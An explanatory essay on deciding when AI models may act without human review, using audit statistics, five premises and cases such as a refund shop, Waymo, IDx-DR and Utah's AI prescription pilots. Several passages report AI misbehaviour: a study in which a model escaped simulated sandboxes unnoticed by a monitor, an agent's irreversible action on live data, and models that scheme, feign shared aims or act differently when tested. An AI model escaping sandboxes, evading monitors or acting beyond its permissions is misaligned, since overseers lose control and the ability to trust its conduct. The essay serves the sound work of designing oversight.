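Each weekly check ignores earlier weeks, so six errors in each of four successive weeks never trigger an alarm. *Sequential tests* pool the weeks. In one version, based on work by the statistician Abraham Wald, a score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.03/0.015, or 2, and each correct judgment multiplies it by 0.97/0.985, or about 0.985. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 3% error rate divided by its probability at 1.5%. If the true rate never exceeds 1.5%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the shop checks it. If the rate is 3% from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 500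 claims, or two and a half weeks.

This test is slow to detect a later rise in the error rate. After 20 good weeks, the score would be so close to zero that it would need about 18 more weeks at 3% to reach 20. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) solves this by never letting the score fall below its starting point. In a simple version, the shop starts at zero, adds each week's errors, subtracts four, and resets any negative score to zero. At a 1.5% error rate the score tends to fall, and at 3% it rises by about two a week.

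| Alarm rule | Average wait to catch a rise to 3% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven errors in a week | 2.5 weeks | 31 weeks |
| Eight errors in a week | 3.9 weeks | 89 weeks |
| CUSUM score of six | 3.6 weeks | 136 weeks |

The CUSUM is faster than the eight-error rule and less prone to false alarms. At $20 a label, the audits cost $4,000 a week. With 7,000 claims a week and a 1.5% error rate, autonomy saves about $21,000, so the audits use up about a fifth of the saving. The rules for withdrawing autonomy determine whether an alarm should end the grant or only start an investigation.

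These audits count wrong judgments, so they may miss misconduct that an agent conceals. AISI told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, which restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to ifeng, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes from the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI had turned off the model's safeguards.

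### When nobody reviews the cases any more

While employees checked every decision, their work produced a label for each claim. After granting the model autonomy, the shop has to produce labels deliberately. It should randomly sample claims as they arrive and hold payment on them so that employees can still ask for the goods back. The model's past decisions can't serve as labels, because a new version that repeated all the old errors would appear to make none.

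The people who label claims may also lose their skill once they rarely handle claims. If they catch only half of the model's errors and never mark a right judgment as wrong, a true error rate of 3% looks like 1.5%. The seven-error alarm would then sound in about 3% of weeks, as if nothing had changed. The shop can measure the share of errors they catch by mixing in 20 old claims a week that the model is known to have judged wrongly. After ten weeks, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

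The weekly sample of 200 claims is about 3% of the shop's 7,000. If employees decide those claims before seeing the model's judgments, their decisions provide the labels, and the work keeps the employees practiced at judging claims.

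## Whether the estimates justify granting autonomy by environment

A deployer rarely needs to know whether a model is trustworthy in general. It needs to know whether this model may decide these cases without review. The answer can differ between environments, because they differ in how often the model errs, what an error costs and how well people would do the same work. The argument for granting autonomy in some environments and withholding it in others has five premises:

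1. *Boundary.* The deployer can specify which cases belong to the environment and recognise a case that doesn't.
2. *Measurement.* It can measure the model's error rate inside the boundary tightly enough to compare it with the break-even rate.
3. *Persistence.* The estimate will hold, or the deployer will notice its failure before the losses grow large.
4. *Severity.* The worst errors are limited in size, or someone can reverse them.
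5. *Comparison.* Human review would not do enough better to repay its cost.

A strong premise can make up for a weak one. When the worst error costs $20, the refund shop can tolerate a 21% error rate, so a rough measurement is enough.

### Boundary

A boundary works best when ordinary software can check it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. None of these conditions depends on the agent's judgment of whether a case is difficult.

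But a case can meet every written condition and still differ from the audited ones. The cracked vase that the shop sold would pass any check on price and category. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road on streets they drove every day. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are weakest when new cases resemble old ones, so they would often miss such differences.

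The boundary only has to exclude the kinds of case that were too rare to appear in the audit, though, such as the power cut. Other hard cases can stay inside it. If 1% of ordinary-looking claims hide a deciding fact, a random audit will include them at that rate, and the measured error rate will reflect the resulting errors. For the excluded cases, the deployer needs a default action that does little harm, such as holding a refund for a day. Stopping a car in the road is a riskier default because it can block a fire engine.

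### Measurement

For common errors, a few hundred to a few thousand labelled claims can be enough to show whether a model meets a 3% limit, and the sample doesn't need to grow with the number of claims the shop later handles.

The arithmetic is much less favourable for rare disasters, and it assumes that somebody knows the right answers. A supporter of autonomy can reply that the same problems apply to employees. If the shop has never audited them, it doesn't know how often they err or cause disasters. The reply works where experts dispute the right answer, because that affects employees and models alike. It is weaker for rare disasters, because every copy of a model has the same flaw, whereas one employee's bad habit affects only that employee's cases. A deployer that can't measure a rare error has to limit the damage it can do, which makes the severity premise more important.

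### Persistence

An estimate doesn't have to last for ever if the deployer can afford the loss before it notices a change. Let *N* be the number of cases a week, *T* the weeks until the deployer notices, and *e*′ the new error rate. Compared with human review, the extra loss is

*NT*(*e*′*L* − *c* − *rL*).

With 7,000 claims a week and the usual prices, a jump to an 8% error rate costs the shop $70,000 for each week it goes unnoticed. The weekly audit of 200 claims would almost certainly catch it in the first week.

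The formula assumes that an audit would reveal the errors. An audit may miss them if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if customers keep the goods and a forged photograph looks genuine.

### Severity

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion for autonomy, because an error that someone can undo becomes an ordinary setback. It describes an incident in which an AI agent took an action on live data that it couldn't undo. The agent's instructions hadn't prevented the damage, but the platform recovered the data from a snapshot. The company's remedies included separating test data from live data and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

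Even when each action is limited, the total loss can be large. A fraudster who can't obtain one refund of $1,000 may obtain 20 of $50. The shop would therefore need to cap the total refunded to each customer and the total the model can pay out in a day, as well as each refund. Armesto and Kolb prove a related result, that permitted steps can form a sequence the organisation would prohibit. Their example is a person who may draft a payment or approve one, but not do both in the same workflow.

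Whether an error is reversed also depends on who bears the harm. A shop can correct a wrongful refusal in a minute if the customer complains, but nobody corrects it if the customer gives up.

### Comparison with human reviewers

The break-even rate depends on the reviewer's error rate, and reviewers' attention lapses. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the person Uber employed to supervise the car had been looking at a phone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which even experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right, and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. Reviewers can therefore get worse at catching a model's errors as the model becomes more accurate.

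Reviewers may also miss the same errors that the model makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* measures this with a ratio,

*ρ* = *P*_escape/(*P*_error × *P*_miss),

where *P*_escape is the share of all cases in which the model errs and the reviewer misses it, *P*_error is the model's error rate, and *P*_miss is the share of errors that the reviewer misses when they come from elsewhere. Suppose the refund model errs on 2% of claims and employees miss 20% of the errors planted to test them. If the two were independent, 0.4% of claims would contain an error that got past both. If the true figure is 1.2%, *ρ* is 3, and the employees are missing 60% of the model's own errors.

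A defender of human review can answer that this is a reason to improve review. Employees can judge a claim before they see the model's decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research that found this reduces over-reliance on the decision. Managers can also plant known errors to keep employees attentive. Both measures raise the cost of review, so the comparison should use the cheapest form of review that catches enough errors.

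People also do work that the break-even rate doesn't include. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists three functions that stay with people: deciding what the system should do, answering for the outcome, and stopping the system. None of these requires a person to approve each action. At the shop, a manager who sets the refund rules, answers for losses and can switch the model off would perform all three.

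### Driverless cars and the operational design domain

The *operational design domain* of a self-driving system is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless taxi can reject a trip that leaves its mapped area, so part of the boundary is easy to enforce. Companies began in a few districts and expanded gradually.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, although Waymo did the analysis itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a claim about deaths would require 275 million miles without one, more than twice what Waymo had driven.

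Waymo's cars had a specific fault that did not show in their good averages. The company recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed school buses that had stopped for children. The Austin school district had noticed the violations because it had its own record of events from cameras on its buses. It had counted about 20, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Stopped school buses are a normal part of the environment where the cars drive, so defining that environment more carefully would not have prevented the violations.

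An operator may also withhold evidence. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, another driverless-car company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after a different car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. The permits had depended partly on Cruise reporting its own failures.

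The early grants of autonomy depended mainly on the boundary premise, since nobody could yet have shown a low death rate. The case for expansion now depends in large part on comparison with human drivers. Severity remains the weakest premise because a fatal crash is irreversible.

### An eye test with no doctor reading the images

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina. If it detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to assess, it gives no result.

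The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. It excluded pregnant patients and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and it required staff to use a particular camera. A clinic can check all of these conditions before taking a photograph.

The supporting trial, led by the device's inventor, Michael Abràmoff, took place at ten primary-care sites. It compared the device's results for 819 patients with those of a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. The researchers set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the device detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and the device achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. But only 198 of the patients had the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%,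 so the true figure could be below the target.

The reliability of an all-clear depends on how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have usable photographs and 10% of them have the disease. At the trial's rates, the device would clear about 829 patients, 13 of whom (1.5%) would have the disease. It would refer the other 171, of whom 84 would be healthy. If 24% had the disease, as in the trial, about 4.3% of the all-clears would be wrong, almost three times the share at 10%.

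The main justification for granting this device autonomy was how well its performance had been measured. The researchers set the targets beforehand and tested the device in the kind of clinic that would use it, against a stronger standard than a single doctor's opinion. The grant was also easier to justify because a missed case was less likely to cause serious harm, since the disease usually develops over years and the patient should have another test in 12 months.

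Later use has strengthened the comparison premise. In a trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, all the young people with diabetes who were offered the device during a clinic visit completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. The device adds a lot when the alternative is a referral that most patients don't follow up, though it may add little when a specialist would see every patient. The participants were aged 8 to 21, outside the original boundary, so the first trial's error rates might not have applied to them.

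### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has run a pilot since January 2026 in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if the drug is on a list of 192 and a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The system can't start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label or bottle, and compares it with pharmacy records. If those records show a different dose,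 the case goes to a clinician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that in the first stage doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. But the agreement requires review for the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. The list has nine classes, so 250 patients spread evenly would give about 28 cases per class. If doctors found no errors, the upper bound on a class's error rate would be about 10% with 28 cases, compared with 1.2% with 250. The list runs from vitamin E to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a wrong renewal can be far more dangerous.

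ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah authorised a second company, Nolla Health, to let AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Both pilots are *staged grants*, which widen a model's autonomy step by step.

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors each |
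| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals a month | 10% of prescriptions a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Requirement for moving on | Named benchmarks without pass marks | Safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, plus written state approval |

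The Doctronic plan may have changed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. The agreement allows the office's director to amend the plan in writing.

After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and considered the other decisions too cautious.

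The 97% figure is generous, because a second doctor could overturn an objection but not an approval. If second doctors had also checked the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only 86%. The doctors also judged each case from information the system had gathered, so they could easily have missed a fact it didn't collect. They worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

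The sample is small too. At a 72% renewal rate, 250 requests would produce 180 renewals. If doctors found five of those inappropriate, or just under 3%, the upper bound on the error rate would be nearly 6%.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

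Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's suspension in April. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy declined, finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". The office's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) lists a doctor's approval of every renewal as one of the main safeguards. This is a good defence of the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the later stages, when doctors won't approve every renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to ask for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

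Much of the disagreement is about which human care the system should be compared with. Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should have to consult a patient's existing health record, and compares the benefits of this requirement with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. A careful doctor with the full record sets a much higher standard than a hurried one with a refill request. The fair comparison is with the care these patients would otherwise get, which for some is a long wait or no renewal.

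The limited severity of possible errors has justified the autonomy granted in Utah so far, because the system can only extend, for at most 90 days, a treatment that a clinician chose. Measurements can't yet justify moving to the next stage, because the benchmarks have no pass marks and the published agreement rates come from the company.

Nolla's targets are clearer, but the samples are also small. If doctors disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, the system meets the 95% target, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. A system whose true agreement is 93% would have about a 29% chance of reaching the target. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none in 600 patients would be 55%. The state is also adding outside evaluators to the programme, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside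 evaluators*. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care without human review.

### Three rules for setting limits

Utah's regulators chose their stages case by case. Researchers have proposed more general rules, which can lead to different decisions about the same environment.

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking a *delegation envelope*. An action belongs to it if the agent has understood the request, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and acted within its authority. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the edge it asks, and outside it the agent escalates the case or does nothing. Since an agent can't always be sure that all four conditions hold, Armesto and Kolb require

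Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ *α*(*R*),

where *R* is the severity of the action and *α* is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. A travel agent might therefore need less confidence to hold a fare than to buy the ticket.

Armesto and Kolb leave the threshold *α* open, but one minus the break-even error rate is a natural choice, which gives 79% for a $20 error and 98.8% for a $2,000 error. This requires a calibrated confidence score. The threshold also covers the risk that an agent breaks a rule, which differs from the risk that it judges wrongly, since an agent can follow every rule and still misjudge a photograph. They have not tested their framework in a deployed system.

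*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets limits by rating an action on how much harm it could do, how reversible it is, how much time there is for review, whether there is an independent check, and whether attackers can influence the inputs. This method doesn't require a probability estimate.

| Highest level of autonomy | Conditions | Example from software security |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Fast automatic reversal, little harm, a strong independent check and little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate alerts |
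| Autonomy within set limits, with audits | All but one of those conditions; or a reversible or checkable action that can't wait for a person | Blocking a source of traffic for a limited time |
| A person approves each action | Serious harm or poor reversibility, with time for informed review | Merging code that controls logins |
| Advice only | No good independent check, with serious harm or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |

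At the returns shop, errors are easy to reverse and the warehouse provides an independent check, but customers can fake photographs. This shop meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy, so the model may act within set limits. At the refund-only shop, fraudsters can shape the inputs and nobody can check the approvals, so the model may only advise. The break-even rule alone would have allowed autonomy there, because the estimated error rate of 2% is below the 3% break-even rate. The criteria account better for doubt about the estimate. Their weakness is that "low" and "high" have no fixed meaning, so an accountable person has to define them.

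A third rule requires higher reliability as people review less of the model's work. If the model's error rate is *e* and reviewers catch a share *k* of its errors before they take effect, the rate of errors that reach customers is *e*(1 − *k*). To keep that rate at or below 3%, the model can err on up to 15% of claims when reviewers catch 80% of its errors, but only 3% when nobody checks. By this reasoning, Nolla's 95% target should rise between stages, because doctors approve every prescription in the first and see only a sample in the last. But *k* may fall as the model improves and reviewers become complacent, so a deployer has to keep measuring it.

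### How firms currently decide

A survey by VentureBeat, a technology publication, gives a rough indication of practice. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July. Only 32% already allowed this in August, and they did so for specific low-risk agents or changes.

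The fall doesn't establish a trend across industry. The August survey had 140 respondents, and each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. A change in respondents' seniority doesn't explain the fall, since the figure also fell from 88% to 61% among people with the final say on purchases.

In the previous year, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before deployment saw one pass and then cause a failure that affected customers. That figure is the share who saw at least one such failure, so the failure rate per system could be much lower. For example, a firm that released 20 features, each with an independent 4.6% chance of such a failure, would have a 61% chance of seeing at least one. Still, the result suggests that many firms have reason to doubt the premise that reliability in testing persists after deployment.

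### Objections to full autonomy

Some researchers oppose full autonomy whatever the error rate. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of autonomy, in which a system achieves set objectives, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They oppose systems that set their own objectives without responsible human oversight, not autonomous AI in general, and they reject any time limit on this position.

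A refund model with a fixed task is at the lowest level of that scale, so the five-premise argument and this position can both be right. They conflict when a deployer treats good audits as permission to remove all oversight. An error audit measures competence, so it could miss two problems that Adewumi and colleagues warn about: a model may pretend to share its developers' aims, and hidden behaviour may appear only after deployment. They also cite Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who found that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. The five premises are compatible with that finding if granting more autonomy requires stronger evidence, but not if some harms are so large that no realistic evidence would be enough. Adewumi and colleagues' first argument concerns a threat to humanity's existence from an AI that replaces its assigned goal with a harmful one.

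### Deferring to AI when nobody can check the answers

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considers granting much more autonomy by "deferring" to AI systems, which means letting them do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. People can't effectively check much of this work. There are no past cases with known answers for whether a plan to align a more capable AI will succeed, so the premise that reliability can be measured fails.

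Greenblatt mostly sets aside two other problems. The essay assumes that developers have separately ruled out *scheming*, in which an AI secretly works against its overseers, and that tests aren't misleading for other reasons, such as a model noticing that it is being tested. Even if both assumptions hold, an honest AI might still have poor judgment on questions where feedback is slow or absent.

Without an error rate, the case for deferring depends on other considerations. One is the hope for a self-correcting process, in which a good enough AI improves the alignment and judgment of its successors, so the first one needn't be perfect. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. He tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that the AIs would manage the risks if they had a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers,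 but this estimate isn't based on an audit.

The rest of the argument depends mostly on how deferring compares with the alternatives. Greenblatt thinks that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. But if developers are highly rushed and can't buy time, he thinks deferring is probably the best option left. Even if it is, the AI's decisions could still be wrong.

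Greenblatt expects deferring to AI systems task by task to matter well before full deference does. For example, people could keep making strategic decisions while AI systems do other work. This resembles granting autonomy by environment, but the tasks hardest to check would still lack labelled cases. A good record on checkable tasks would support handing AI systems more tasks of the same kind, but it would be much weaker evidence about their strategic judgment.

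### Three refund environments

The returns shop qualifies for autonomy because it opens every returned parcel within a day, so it can measure errors cheaply and notice changes quickly. At a 2% error rate and $20 an error, unreviewed claims cost an average of 40 cents each, compared with $4.20 with review. Even if the error rate quadrupled, skipping review would still save money. A photograph that misleads the model does limited damage, because the shop will discover an empty box the next day.

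The refund-only shop does not qualify for autonomy, although its estimated error rate of 2% is also below its limit. False approvals leave no trace there, so the shop can't tell whether the estimate still holds. Autonomy would save $2 a claim, or about $180,000 over three months, but an unnoticed jump to an 8% error rate at the start of that period would lose about $900,000. Autonomy would lose money on average if the chance of such a jump were more than one in six, and the shop has no good way to estimate that chance. It should use the model only for advice until it can get reliable labels, for instance by inspecting a random sample of the goods.

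The shop from the first example falls between these two. The error rate on its ceramics claims exceeds the 3% limit, so employees still handle them. The other 6,300 claims a week are for clothing and have an error rate of 0.5%, but nobody knows how fraudsters will respond once employees stop checking, so the shop could grant autonomy for these claims in stages.

| Stage | What the model decides alone | Requirement for moving on |
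|---|---|---|
| Parallel judging | Nothing; employees judge clothing claims before seeing its decisions | At most six errors in 400 random claims |
| Limited release | A random tenth of clothing claims, with payment held for a week | Eight weeks of audits without an alarm |
| Full release | All clothing claims, with a monthly cap for each customer | The grant ends after six months unless the shop renews it |

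A model with a 0.5% error rate has a better than 99% chance of passing the first stage. The second stage loses $850 a week, because autonomy saves $5 on each of 630 claims, or $3,150, while auditing 200 of them costs $4,000. In return, the shop gets evidence and a smaller loss if something goes wrong. If the error rate jumped to 8%, the limited release would lose $6,300 a week compared with review, while the full release would lose $63,000. At full release with a 0.5% error rate, autonomy would save $27,500 a week after audit costs.

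Like any small pilot, the limited release can't show how fraudsters will adapt. The shop therefore needs a *withdrawal rule*, written before the grant begins, that says what will end it. If the running error score from the weekly audits reaches six, employees immediately resume checking every clothing claim and investigate afterwards. If the model, its instructions or its tools change, the shop returns to parallel judging until it has tested the new version. If the model pays out more than a customer's cap, the shop stops all the model's payments, because a control that should have made this impossible has failed.

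Someone who doesn't gain from the savings should have the power to apply the withdrawal rule. The shop also needs enough trained employees to check 6,300 claims a week at short notice, or a plan to delay refunds while it finds the staff. If it dismisses its reviewers as soon as the full release begins, it won't be able to carry out the rule.
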